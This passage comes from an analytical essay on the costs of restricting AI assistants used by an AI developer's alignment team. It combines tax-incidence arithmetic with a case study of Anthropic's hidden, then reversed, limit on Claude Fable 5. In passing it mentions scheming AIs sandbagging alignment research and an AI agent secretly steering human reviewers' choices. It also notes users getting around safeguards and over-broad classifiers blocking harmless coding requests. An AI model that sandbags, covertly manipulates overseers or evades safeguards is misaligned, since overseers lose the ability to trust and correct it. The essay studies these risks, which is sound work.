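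Gooen (2026) argues in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* that using expensive safety measures needn't make a company lose out to one that doesn't use them. That common objection assumes the company applies the measures to everything its AIs do. If it used them only on the 0.1% of actions that could lead to catastrophe, it could make those actions 100 times as expensive and raise its total costs by only about 10%. Banks and other firms already do something similar when they let a few trusted employees handle the company's accounts and make everyone else go through them.

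The arithmetic is the same as Larkmoor's, but the spending has a different purpose. Gooen wants the most critical work to go to the most reliable AIs, which might be slower, more transparent or more thoroughly vetted. Larkmoor's restriction gives the alignment team AIs that can do less, which may or may not make them more reliable, depending on the restriction. Gooen's list of critical tasks also includes developing and deploying frontier models, so the capabilities team would need the more expensive, more reliable AIs too. He accepts that his plan would fail if the danger were spread widely across tasks, as it is when every customer's copy has knowledge of weapons.

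For that kind of danger, restricting only the alignment team's copies is less efficient than restricting every copy, despite the smaller tax. In the earlier example, with 100,000 customers' copies and 100 for the alignment team, it removes only about a thousandth as much risk but loses a twentieth as much research output. It therefore removes about a fiftieth as much risk per unit of research lost. Restricting every copy also loses sales, which narrows the gap, but those sales would have to be a very large part of the total loss to close it.

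The comparison is different for dangers that arise mainly in the alignment team's own work, such as an assistant with hacking skills that can reach the systems where the next model is training. Restricting the team's copies might remove much of that risk, and if the team seldom uses the skill, the tax is close to the top row of the table. The argument from a smaller tax is then sound, but mainly because the restriction does some good while hindering the alignment team little. The small tax on the company adds little to the argument.

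A low alignment tax is a disadvantage when the restriction does little good. Competition tends to eliminate safety measures that make a product worse, because customers leave, but customers would never notice this one. A company could keep a harmful restriction on its alignment team for years without customer complaints or a noticeable change in revenue.

### Measures that pay for themselves

Some people argue that the tax can be negative, meaning a safety measure makes a system more useful as well as safer. Companies would then adopt the measure out of self-interest. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers worked on RLHF partly to align AI, and it also turned text predictors into assistants that people would pay for. Leike reports that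 people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

Advocates also cite OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model that did better on multi-step problems than earlier models and was harder to jailbreak. In another of their examples, a company that sells a research tool to scientists might have its AI break each question into small steps that a person can check, which would make the AI easier to oversee and its answers more accurate. Advocates accept that some trade-offs would remain, but they want researchers to look for methods that improve both safety and usefulness, because companies will keep making AI more capable in any case.

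Critics reply that the training in the RLHF example teaches a model both to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests, and that the helpfulness accounts for the higher sales. A model that also refuses some requests is probably slightly less useful to customers than one trained only to be helpful, so on that comparison the tax is small but positive. They also point out that a safety method can improve a product and still leave safe AI harder to build than dangerous AI.

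Regardless of who is right about RLHF, the argument depends on a benefit to the product. When only the safety copies are restricted, Larkmoor's customers get the same unrestricted model as before, so they have no reason to pay more or to choose Larkmoor over a competitor. Customers who care about safety would presumably ask what Larkmoor had done to the model it sells, so the restriction may not make the company look responsible to them either.

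The restriction could still leave the alignment team no slower if it made the assistants more reliable, because researchers would spend less time checking for cheating or repairing the damage from mistakes. By the speed formula, a restricted assistant that can do 78% of the work has to work 13 times as fast as people, instead of 10 times, for the team to match its unrestricted speed. Less checking might conceivably make up that difference. If the assistant can do less than 72% of the work, no improvement is enough, because people's share alone takes longer than the whole project would with an unrestricted assistant. A restriction that stops an assistant from running experiments would almost certainly put it below 72%.

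The argument for negative taxes may count against the restriction. If alignment research sometimes produces methods that make AI more useful, as it did with RLHF, Larkmoor loses future products when it slows that research down. An alignment team working at half speed would probably take longer to find the next such method. The 2.5% estimate leaves this loss out because it treats every part of the company's research as equally valuable.

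## Who pays for the restriction

Larkmoor's restriction applies only to the alignment team's copies, but people outside the team may bear some of the burden. If the team gets half as much done, Larkmoor can postpone its next release, release the model with less testing, or spend more to make up the lost work. Each choice burdens different people, some of whom will never have heard of the restriction.

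### Where the cost ends up

Economists distinguish between the people a government charges for a tax and the people who end up poorer because of it. They use the term "tax incidence" for how the burden is divided. Suppose a city charges landlords $100 a month for each flat, and the landlords raise rents by $70 in response. Tenants then bear 70% of the tax, even though the landlords pay it to the city.

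The split depends on how easily each side can change its behaviour. In a simple model of a competitive market, the buyers' share of a small tax is:

buyers' share = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. If a 1% higher rent would lead landlords to offer 0.7% more flats and tenants to rent 0.3% fewer, tenants bear 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 70%, of a city charge on landlords. Tenants bear more than landlords because they have fewer alternatives. They would bear the same share if the city charged tenants directly.

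Larkmoor's teams don't trade research at a market price, so the formula can't divide the burden among them. But here too, whoever can't easily avoid the burden tends to bear it. It falls first on the alignment team, whose output drops to 51% of its former level in the running example. Who bears it after that depends on how Larkmoor's managers respond.

| What Larkmoor does about the lost work | Who bears most of the cost |
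|---|---|
| Expects the alignment team to work longer hours | The alignment team |
| Postpones the release until the safety assessment is complete | The sales arm, and customers waiting for the model |
| Moves people and computing power from the capabilities team | The capabilities team |
| Hires more people | Larkmoor's owners, or customers if prices rise |
| Releases the model on time with less testing | Customers and the public |

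Longer hours can't make up for much of the loss. Someone who used to work 40 hours a week would have to work about 79 to get the same amount done.

The capabilities team loses nothing at first, because its own copies keep every ability. It may save some effort, since an alignment team that finds fewer problems will ask for fewer changes to the next model. The restriction starts to hurt the capabilities team only if Larkmoor delays the release or takes away some of the team's staff.

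As paying customers, outside safety researchers could use better assistants than Larkmoor's own alignment team could. But they can't study the next model before its release unless Larkmoor lets them, and they would have fewer of the team's published methods to build on.

The public's share of the cost is easiest to overlook. Suppose the next model has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $10 billion of damage. A full assessment would catch the flaw 80% of the time, and a shortened one 60% of the time. Shortening the assessment raises the chance of releasing a flawed model from 0.2% to 0.4%, and the expected damage from $20 million to $40 million. If Larkmoor would pay for a tenth of any damage through lawsuits and lost business, the shorter assessment costs the company an expected $2 million and everyone else $18 million.

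If waiting for the full assessment would cost $10 million in sales, Larkmoor saves a net $8 million by not waiting, while everyone else loses $18 million. Economists call that $18 million loss an externality because it falls on people outside the decision. Larkmoor would have a financial reason to wait only if it expected to pay for more than half of the damage. Customers who distrust Larkmoor can switch to a competitor, but switching would not protect them or anyone else from a pandemic or a large cyberattack.

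### Who would improve the restriction

With effort, developers can often make a restriction less disruptive. They might train a filter to separate dangerous virology from ordinary biology more accurately, or let an assistant run harmless code without asking permission. At Larkmoor, the people who would benefit most from these improvements have the least say in whether developers work on them.

If engineers could develop a more precise restriction that let the alignment team's assistant do 70% of the work instead of 50%, the team's loss would fall from 49% to 24%. If safety is 5% of Larkmoor's research, the company would regain about 1.2% of its total research output. If every copy were restricted, the company would regain about 25% from the same improvement, and customers would also get a better product.

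The alignment team would want a better method of restricting its copies, but it doesn't set the policy and would have to ask for money from managers whose own targets may not depend on the team's research. The sales team has no reason to contribute because its copies are unrestricted. The restriction could therefore stay crude even if improving it would cost little.

The alignment team has some bargaining power if its members can leave. Workers who can easily find other jobs usually bear less of a tax on their employer, because the employer must pay them enough to keep them. Similarly, Larkmoor might loosen the restriction if its best alignment researchers threatened to join a company with better assistants. The threat is less credible if the researchers believe their leaving would make the next model more dangerous.

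### Making up the loss with staff and computing power

Larkmoor's managers could reply that a larger budget would make up for the alignment team's loss. In the running example, a year's research takes 0.28 years with the unrestricted assistant and 0.55 years with the restricted one. If the team's output grows in proportion to its staff and computing power, it would need about 1.96 times as much of both (0.55 / 0.28) to keep its former pace. A team that used 5% of the research budget would now need 9.8% of the original total. If Larkmoor took the difference from the capabilities team, that team's budget would shrink by about 5%.

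The extra 4.8% is nearly twice the 2.5% of research output that Larkmoor would otherwise lose, because the new staff would also have restricted assistants and would work just as slowly. The resources the team needs depend heavily on how strict the restriction is. It would need only 1.32 times its former resources if the assistant could still do 70% of the work, but 3.57 times with no assistant at all.

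The figure of 1.96 also assumes that people wait while the assistant works. If they start another project instead, how many projects the team can finish depends on how much of each one people have to do. The restriction raises their share from 20% to 50%, so the team would need 2.5 times as many people to finish the same number, but less computing power for its assistants.

Output may not grow in proportion to resources either. New staff need training, larger teams spend more time coordinating, and some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If output grows with the team's resources raised to the power *a*, the team needs:

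resources needed = 1.96^(1/*a*)

When *a* is 1, the team needs 1.96 times its former resources. When *a* is 0.7, doubling the resources raises output by only 62%, so the team needs about 2.6 times its former resources. When *a* is 0.5, it needs nearly four times as much.

Larkmoor would also have to find the extra researchers. If its alignment team grew from 50 to 98 by hiring from universities and non-profits, its own research might recover, but those groups would lose 48 researchers. Much of the loss in safety research would then have shifted from Larkmoor to those groups.

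A company can expand a safety team quickly when a product depends on it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on Fable 5's safeguards in the month before launch by transferring staff from other teams. Those teams then had fewer people for their own work. But Anthropic needed the safeguards to sell the model to the public, whereas Larkmoor would be adding staff to offset a restriction its customers never see.

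If Larkmoor compensated the team in full, its managers would have a reason to improve the restriction, because they would be paying for it every year. The danger is that they might later cut the extra budget and keep the restriction.

### Using the customers' copies instead

An alignment researcher at Larkmoor could open an ordinary customer account and use the unrestricted model there. Larkmoor could forbid this in its employment rules and block the customer website on work computers, but it would struggle to stop someone from asking a question on a personal phone.

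Using customers' copies would get around some restrictions more easily than others. If the team's assistant lacks knowledge of virology, a researcher can ask a customer's copy and paste the answer into a document. If the assistant lacks permission to run experiments, a customer's copy can write the code, but it has no access to the machines where Larkmoor trains its next model. If customers' copies could do half of the work that the restricted assistant no longer can, AI would do 65% of the team's work, and the team's loss would fall from 49% to 33%.

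Using an unrestricted copy might defeat the purpose of the restriction. To get useful help, the researcher would have to tell that copy about Larkmoor's tests or the next model's behaviour. If Larkmoor had restricted the team's copies to keep dangerous abilities away from that information, the two would now be together in an account that its internal monitoring may not cover. Larkmoor could avoid this by providing a supervised unrestricted copy for particular tasks, but then the restriction would no longer cover all of the team's work.

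Larkmoor's employment rules don't bind a safety researcher at a university, who can buy the product. To restrict outside safety researchers too, Larkmoor would have to ask customers about their work or infer it from their requests. Customers could lie, and inferring their work from requests would also restrict people in neighbouring fields.

### The limit on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic restricted requests by subject in June 2026 to limit the help outsiders got with building advanced AI. That restriction applied only to the public, the reverse of Larkmoor's.

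On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It released Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described new safeguards for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and against distillation (training one model on another's answers). The announcement did not mention a safeguard in the 319-page system card that covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples of this work were pretraining systems, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design.

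When Anthropic's software detected such a request, it would make the model less effective without telling the user. According to the original description, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic could change the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity while it ran, or make small changes to the model through extra training. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

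The original reason for the restriction, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), was that recent models had become able to speed up their own development. In its revised system card, Anthropic said it worried about helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, though it was unsure how serious this danger was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. Anthropic argued that without a technical limit, the developers most willing to break that rule would benefit most.

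Anthropic also considered the risk of a misaligned Claude undermining research at another major developer. It counted the limit as partial protection, because competitors would have less reason to use Fable for that research.

Other people also saw commercial motives. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defends Anthropic's right to stop competitors from using its best model against it, and suggests that the company's motives may have been partly competitive. One reader guessed that Anthropic feared Fable would reveal trade secrets because the company had trained it on internal documents.

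### The reversal

Researchers and developers began objecting within hours of the launch, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling" and Anthropic "anti-safety". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolies. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, joked that Fable would become "a bit dumb" at the AI part of research on Alzheimer's disease.

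Anthropic apologised the next day and promised to make the limit visible. In a statement that appears in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said that Claude Opus 4.8 would now answer the affected requests and that users would see whenever this happened. Developers who connect their own software to Fable would get a refusal with a reason, and could choose to have Opus 4.8 answer instead.

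Anthropic had hidden the limit so that it could launch quickly and block few harmless requests. If users can see when they have triggered a safeguard, they can keep rewording a request until it gets through. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the developer must then block a much wider range of requests, including more harmless ones. But users who can't see a limit may suspect it whenever they get a poor answer. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that visibly switching to Opus 4.8 would do less harm than secret changes, even if the switch happened ten times as often.

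The choice between a hidden and a visible limit also affects who bears the burden. The hidden limit heavily burdened a few users and made many others anxious. The visible limit probably affects more people directly, but they know about it and can take the task to another company's model.

The speed of the reversal supports the argument about incentives. Customers and prominent researchers complained in public, and Anthropic changed the policy within days. Larkmoor's alignment team would have to complain to its own managers, and confidentiality rules might keep it from complaining to anyone else.

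Anthropic also considered whether the restriction harmed the model itself. Early prototypes of the hidden limit caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning, along with what Anthropic called apparent distress. Neither the hidden limit it launched nor the visible one that replaced it increased those signs of distress. These measurements don't show whether an AI model can suffer.

### Who bore the cost of the limit

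Most Fable users lost very little. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software engineering tasks, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. Users whose requests triggered a safeguard lost more. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 made the training of a small language model about 70 times as fast on average, compared with 33 times for Opus 4.8.

That gap gives a rough idea of how much help a developer might lose when Opus 4.8 takes over. It probably overstates the loss for persistent users, because Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of further improvements, and a user could tell it to keep going.

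Outside safety researchers could lose the same help as Anthropic's competitors. For example, *Deep Ignorance* trained its filtered models from scratch, which required a pretraining system. A request for help repairing such a system may look almost the same whether the goal is to test a safety filter or to build a competing product. Anthropic expected its safeguard to leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected, but its estimate of 0.03% did not separate safety researchers from competitors.

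The restriction has hindered outside research in at least one case. Kirgis and colleagues could not include Fable 5 in their experiment on whether agents can do open-ended AI research. Their question is directly relevant to how soon AI might speed up its own development, the danger Anthropic first cited as its reason for the restriction.

The objections in Goldman's article mostly concern secrecy and the concentration of power, and none is specifically about the boundary between safety and capabilities research. Critics disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead. Willison wanted it to drop this kind of refusal entirely, while *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* supports limiting competitors and suggests a list of approved users as one alternative to secret changes. Such a list could have included safety researchers, but the trusted access programmes Anthropic announced at launch were for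 cybersecurity and biology.

Anthropic's own researchers appear to have been exempt. The company's stated worry was about other developers, and its staff had used Mythos 5 extensively in research and engineering before the launch. In one session Anthropic describes, an employee who studies the internal workings of models wanted to steer a model in a new direction, and Claude built the tools, ran the experiment and reported the results. In another, an engineer on the safeguards team had Claude translate a set of safety tests into six languages.

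These sessions came from a nearly final version of the model, and Anthropic drew them from a mixture of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. They show Anthropic giving its best model to people who work on safety, with permission to run code. The sessions alone don't prove that staff were exempt, because neither task resembles building a frontier model. Jeremy Howard, a researcher quoted by Goldman, objected that Anthropic was keeping its top model for its own frontier research while obstructing everyone else's.

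It is less clear whether the limit applied to outside partners using Mythos 5. Anthropic attached it to Fable 5 by name and described Mythos 5 as having "relevant safeguards lifted". But Anthropic lifts safeguards one field at a time. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, while the planned biology programme would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones. A partner looking for software vulnerabilities does not obviously need help pretraining a language model.

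### Changes after June 2026

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on July 1, after the government lifted the controls. American users had lost access to it for nearly three weeks, though the rule applied only to foreign nationals.

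Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. But it flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so ordinary programmers bore part of the burden of better security.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it reported that the model's cybersecurity safeguards blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's had at launch. Every user could now ask the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic's introduction to Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields but does not mention frontier LLM development, so it is unclear whether that field is still restricted.

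Vetted users could access Mythos 5.1 through a Life Sciences Verification Program, and Anthropic planned to add access through a Cyber Verification Program. Neither program is for AI safety research, so an outside alignment researcher who wanted fewer restrictions would have had to qualify as a biologist or a cybersecurity specialist.

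## Whether safety work falls behind capabilities work

Larkmoor's alignment team can work faster than it did before AI assistants existed and still fall behind the capabilities team. Its absolute pace is the amount of safety research it does in a year, and its relative pace is that amount compared with what the capabilities team does in the same year. A safety-only restriction can lower either or both, depending on what Larkmoor would have done instead.

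### Absolute and relative pace

In the running example, an unrestricted assistant makes a team 3.57 times as fast as people working alone, and a restricted one makes it 1.82 times as fast. The table shows how much work each team does in twelve months, measured in the months it would take without an assistant.

| Arrangement | Capabilities work | Safety work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 42.9 months | 42.9 months | None |
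| Across-the-board restriction | 21.8 months | 21.8 months | None |
| Safety-only restriction | 42.9 months | 21.8 months | 21 months |

The safety-only restriction roughly halves the alignment team's output if Larkmoor would otherwise have left every copy unrestricted. If Larkmoor would otherwise have restricted every copy, the alignment team does 21.8 months of work either way, but the capabilities team now does almost twice as much. Any harm to safety in that case comes from capabilities work outpacing safety work.

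Unlike in most fields, a gap like this matters in alignment because researchers study models that the capabilities team keeps replacing. A method that works on this year's model may fail on the next. In the example, the alignment team needs almost 24 months to do as much work as the capabilities team does in 12.

Months of work are a crude measure, though. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, Griffin points out that there is no fixed rate for converting progress in alignment into progress in capabilities. Alignment might need far more research than capabilities, or far less. The important thing is to solve alignment for a given level of capability by the time AI reaches that level.

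### The frontier and the safe range

*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, describes the same problem using two feedback loops. In one, a developer uses capable AIs to build more capable ones, which advances what Carlsmith calls the capability frontier, the level of the developer's most capable AI. In the other, the developer uses AIs it can handle safely to improve its safety methods, which lets it safely use more capable AIs for further safety work. This widens the safety range, the levels of capability the developer can handle without losing control. The developer is in danger when the frontier moves beyond the range.

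Carlsmith worries most about cases where the first loop takes off while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and few. He expects those people to run out of time unless developers deliberately hold capabilities back. Larkmoor's policy creates a milder version of this problem, because the capabilities team gets the full benefit of each new model while the alignment team gets only as much as the restriction allows.

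Carlsmith acknowledges that the picture leaves a lot out. It treats capability as a single quantity, although a model may be superhuman at hacking and poor at judging evidence. Critics add that the safety range depends on how a company behaves as well as on what its researchers know. Larkmoor might be able to handle a certain model if it did everything right, but not if its managers released the model before the alignment team had finished assessing it.

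The frontier could also leave the range even if AI sped up both kinds of work equally. One argument for this compares when capabilities research will let someone build an AI able to cause a global catastrophe with when alignment research will let someone align that AI. If alignment research is on course to finish later when AIs take over most of the research, speeding up both equally won't change the order. To finish first, alignment research would have to gain more from AI than capabilities research does.

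As an invented example, capabilities research at the old pace would take 60 months to reach its threshold, and alignment research would take 72 months to reach its own.

| Arrangement | Capabilities research finishes after | Alignment research finishes after | Alignment is late by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistants | 60 months | 72 months | 12 months |
| No restriction | 16.8 months | 20.2 months | 3.4 months |
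| Across-the-board restriction | 33 months | 39.6 months | 6.6 months |
| Safety-only restriction | 16.8 months | 39.6 months | 22.8 months |

Unrestricted assistants shorten the delay from 12 months to 3.4, but alignment remains just as far behind capabilities, because in those 3.4 months the capabilities team does work that would have taken 12 months at the old pace. Under the safety-only restriction, alignment research finishes on the same date as it would if Larkmoor restricted every copy, but the dangerous model becomes possible 16 months sooner.

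The restriction can also make alignment research finish after capabilities research when it would otherwise have finished first. If alignment research had only 48 months of work left, an unrestricted team would finish in 13.4 months, comfortably before the capabilities team. A restricted team would take 26.4 months and finish almost ten months after the capabilities team. The restricted team would finish first only if it had no more than about half as much work left as the capabilities team.

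The argument for a persistent lag has at least three weak points, and its proponent is not very confident in it. First, AI might speed up capabilities research less than alignment research, because capabilities progress depends more on buying hardware and alignment depends more on ideas. The proponent replies that developers may rely on hardware partly because careful engineering is expensive, and AI could make it cheap. Second, companies might assign more of their automated researchers to alignment. But they could already assign more of their human researchers to it, and mostly haven't. Several companies will probably automate research at about the same time, so most of their combined research capacity would have to move to alignment. A company that made this change alone would fall behind, because capabilities progress speeds up further capabilities research more than alignment progress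 speeds up further alignment research. Third, alignment might be easy, though the proponent thinks it would be reckless to count on that.

A safety-only restriction makes the first two escapes harder. It lowers the alignment team's gain from AI and increases the share of Larkmoor's resources the team needs to keep up with capabilities work.

### How large a share safety would need

Let *r* be the amount of safety work that Larkmoor needs for each unit of capabilities work, and let *g* be how many times as much the capabilities team achieves with the same resources. If output grows in proportion to resources, the share that safety needs is:

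safety's share = *rg* / (1 + *rg*)

With no restriction, the teams are equally productive and *g* is 1. If Larkmoor needs one unit of safety work for every four of capabilities work, *r* is 1/4 and safety's share is 20%. Under the safety-only restriction, *g* rises to 3.57 / 1.82, or 1.96, and the share rises to about 33%.

If the extra resources for safety come from the capabilities team, its share falls from 80% to 67% and its output falls by 16%. That is much more than the 2.5% by which the restriction seemed to reduce Larkmoor's research output when safety was 5% of its research and nobody tried to keep the two kinds of work in proportion. If Larkmoor leaves safety's share at 20%, it gets one unit of safety work for every 7.9 units of capabilities work, about half of what it needs.

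A milder restriction changes the split of resources much less. If the restricted assistant can still do 70% of the alignment team's work, the team needs 25% of the resources, compared with 47% if it has no assistant.

The required ratio of one unit of safety work to four of capabilities work is invented, and nobody knows the true one. A company that spends 5% of its research resources on safety gets one unit of safety work for every 19 of capabilities work even with no restriction. If it needed one for every four, it would already be far behind, and a safety-only restriction would lower the ratio to one for every 37.

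### Research that is unsafe to check

These calculations assume that an unrestricted assistant would help both teams equally. Griffin suspects that alignment research is harder to automate because its results are harder to check safely. Researchers learn most from trying something and observing the outcome, but the most direct test is often the most dangerous. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict its effect on them.

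Alignment researchers have to rely on substitutes for the direct tests that capabilities researchers can usually run on their ideas, as Bowkis and colleagues also argue. In Griffin's view, the value of even a vague business task, such as writing a document about a company's culture, might eventually show up in the company's profits. A developer can use such results to train an AI to do the task better, but alignment research may offer no safe results of this kind.

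Automated capabilities research may produce very dangerous AI, and Griffin does not claim otherwise, but the tests that guide the research usually aren't dangerous. If that difference persists as AIs improve, automated alignment research could fall behind even on a problem it could have solved given enough time.

Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people judge it. They judge "number-go-up" research by whether a score has improved, and normal science by whether a hypothesis fits the data or a proof is correct. For conceptual research, as in philosophy, they have little to rely on except thinking about it. Capabilities research includes a lot of number-go-up research. Much alignment research is normal science, which people have a good record of judging, but some is conceptual, and there their record is much weaker.

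Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about the part of alignment research that resembles normal science. Companies also want AIs to do biology and physics, so they have commercial reasons to work out how to judge such research. Difficulty judging research will also slow capabilities work to some extent. And automated researchers who can run alignment experiments could help people find better ways to judge the conceptual part. But he warns that companies may automate capabilities research well before the other sciences, in which case these solutions could come too late.

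One forecaster tried to estimate which kinds of AI research would speed up first, scoring five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher overall score meant that AI would probably speed up the area sooner. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21. Software that helps models act as agents came first at 7.35, and alignment theory came last at 4.04. The two groups overlapped, with testing models for dangerous capabilities (5.93) scoring higher than improving pretraining methods (5.37).

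Of the two factors with the most weight, one favours capabilities work and the other favours safety work. Capabilities areas average 7.5 for how easily researchers can tell whether they have succeeded, while safety areas average 3.4. Safety areas average 8.1 for how much extra labour helps without extra computing power, while capabilities areas average 4.5. The forecaster spent about a week on the estimates and combined personal judgements with ratings from language models, so the exact totals mean little. The conflict between the two factors matters more, because the effect of restricting assistants depends on why safety work is slow. A better assistant should help a lot if there is too little labour, but may not help much if people can't check the work.

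David Demitri Africa adds that tasks are easier to automate when they are well specified, have plenty of training data and draw on few fields. On that basis, AI will take over the engineering in alignment research first, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model or implementing a method from a paper. The experiments so far fit this pattern, since Anthropic's automated researchers did well on measurable problems and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study failed mainly in judgement.

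Even the engineering sometimes needs people. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* notes that benchmarks become too easy as models improve, so researchers have to adapt them to each model. If the capabilities team worked faster, researchers would have to do this more often.

### When human judgement sets the pace

Bowkis and colleagues describe how people's role might change as automation advances. At first, AIs run experiments and write tests, while people choose the goals, interpret the results and put together the safety assessment. Later, AIs propose new approaches and increasingly write the assessments, while people act more like a funding body that reviews its grantees' work. At both stages, a shortage of good human judgement could limit how much reliable safety research the team produces.

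Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get a second chance, because a mistaken assessment can lead a developer to release a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake. In most sciences, later work eventually exposes bad judgement, as when experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon the aether, an invisible substance that many in the nineteenth century believed light travelled through. Unlike a team that knows it has failed to find a solution, an alignment team with an undetected error thinks it has succeeded, and its output looks like rapid progress.

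Limited review capacity makes the pace of safety work harder to measure. If unrestricted assistants let Larkmoor's alignment team produce twice as many papers, but reviewers can properly check only half of them, the team has not necessarily doubled its progress. If the assistants produce 50 results a month and the reviewers can check 10, halving the output to 25 would slow the team very little, because the reviewers would still have more than they can check.

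In a version of the running example with this limit, an unrestricted assistant does only 40% of the alignment team's work, because the rest depends on human judgement. The restriction again removes three-eighths of the assistant's tasks, leaving it with 25% of the team's work. In twelve months, the team does 18.8 months' worth of work at the old pace without the restriction and 15.5 months' worth with it. The restriction reduces the team's output by 17% instead of 49%. But the capabilities team still does 42.9 months' worth of work, so safety falls about 27 months behind with the restriction and 24 months behind without it, and lifting the restriction would close only a small part of the gap.

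*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, makes a similar but broader argument that the main barriers to alignment research are structural, and that automating the research will produce useful progress only if people build the institutions to support it. The paper disputes the view that a lack of capable AI holds alignment research back, and that better AIs will therefore speed it up as they become more dangerous. Some forecasters have inferred from that view that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

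If that is right, Larkmoor could remove the restriction and still see little improvement, for example if nobody had the authority to act on the alignment team's findings. It would also be a mistake to wait for better assistants before building those institutions. But the paper does not show that better assistants are useless, since a weak assistant could become the next barrier once Larkmoor had removed the others.

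People may also slow safety research less than these arguments imply. Carlsmith points out that AIs could continue their research while people evaluate it, and people would step in only when they found a problem. This would be faster, but it depends on people noticing the problems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that an AI agent was secretly promoting. A reviewer who mostly accepts an assistant's recommendations slows the research without making it much safer.

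The capabilities team has a stronger incentive to remove people from its work than the safety team does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. They expect competition to push companies to hand more of this work to AI, because each step people give up brings a larger gain than the last.

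In the running example, people do 20% of the capabilities team's work. If the team cut that share to 10%, it would work 5.3 times as fast as people alone, up from 3.57, and at 5% it would work 6.9 times as fast. A restricted alignment team in which people still did half of the work would stay at 1.82 times. The capabilities team would go from about twice the alignment team's speed to almost four times. So the restriction can put the alignment team further behind over time even if Larkmoor never tightens it.

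The alignment team can't safely skip all the checks that a capabilities team can. A program that speeds up training works if the training runs faster, even if nobody understands it. A safety assessment is supposed to give people good reason to believe that a model is safe, and it may not do that if nobody has checked it.

Scheming could widen the gap in a way that is hard to see. Carlsmith notes that a scheming AI might deliberately do worse in some fields than in others. For example, it could work hard for the capabilities team and hold back its best ideas from the alignment team. If the restriction made such sabotage less likely, it could help safety work keep up with capabilities work. In the running example, though, sabotage would have to spoil almost half of the unrestricted team's output before the restricted team came out ahead.

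### Whether safety work gains more from thinking

Greenblatt and Stastny expect extra thinking, relative to extra computing power, to help safety work more than capabilities work, which is a reason to hope that safety could catch up. In Redwood Research's essay, they hope that as AIs make thinking abundant, the extra effort that safety requires will shrink compared with the effort that goes into capabilities.

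A simple formula shows what this would mean for Larkmoor. Let the output of a research team be:

output = thinking^*a* × computing power^(1 − *a*)

The exponent *a* measures how much the work depends on thinking. For illustration, let *a* be 0.8 for safety work and 0.4 for capabilities work. If AI gives both teams ten times as much thinking and their computing power stays the same, capabilities work becomes 2.5 times as fast and safety work 6.3 times as fast. In this example, safety work would catch up without any change in the budget.

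Halving the amount of useful thinking would reduce the output of capabilities work by 24% and of safety work by 43%. Larkmoor would be weakening assistants in safety work, where they do the most good.

But the same assumption also means that safety work can lose some thinking without falling behind. With half as much extra thinking as the capabilities team, the alignment team would still work 3.6 times as fast as before, compared with 2.5 times for the capabilities team. It would become the slower team only if the restriction took away more than about two-thirds of its thinking. If human judgement is the limit instead, the restriction slows the alignment team less, but the team is likely to fall behind anyway.

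The formula assumes that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, which is not always true. A brilliant assistant that can't run experiments may have to wait for a person to run them. This delay is more like the bottlenecks in the running example than a general loss of thinking.

A commenter on *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment* doubts that thinking has such an advantage, at least if AI companies are right about their own research. Anthropic has said it needs to build frontier models in order to do safety research on them. If so, safety experiments will need more computing power as models grow, however much thinking is available. The commenter suspects that people underrate theoretical work, which needs less computing power. Alignment teams do both kinds of work, so the answer probably varies by project. Theoretical work would suffer most from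 a restriction on reasoning, and experiments from a ban on running code.

### What companies report about their pace

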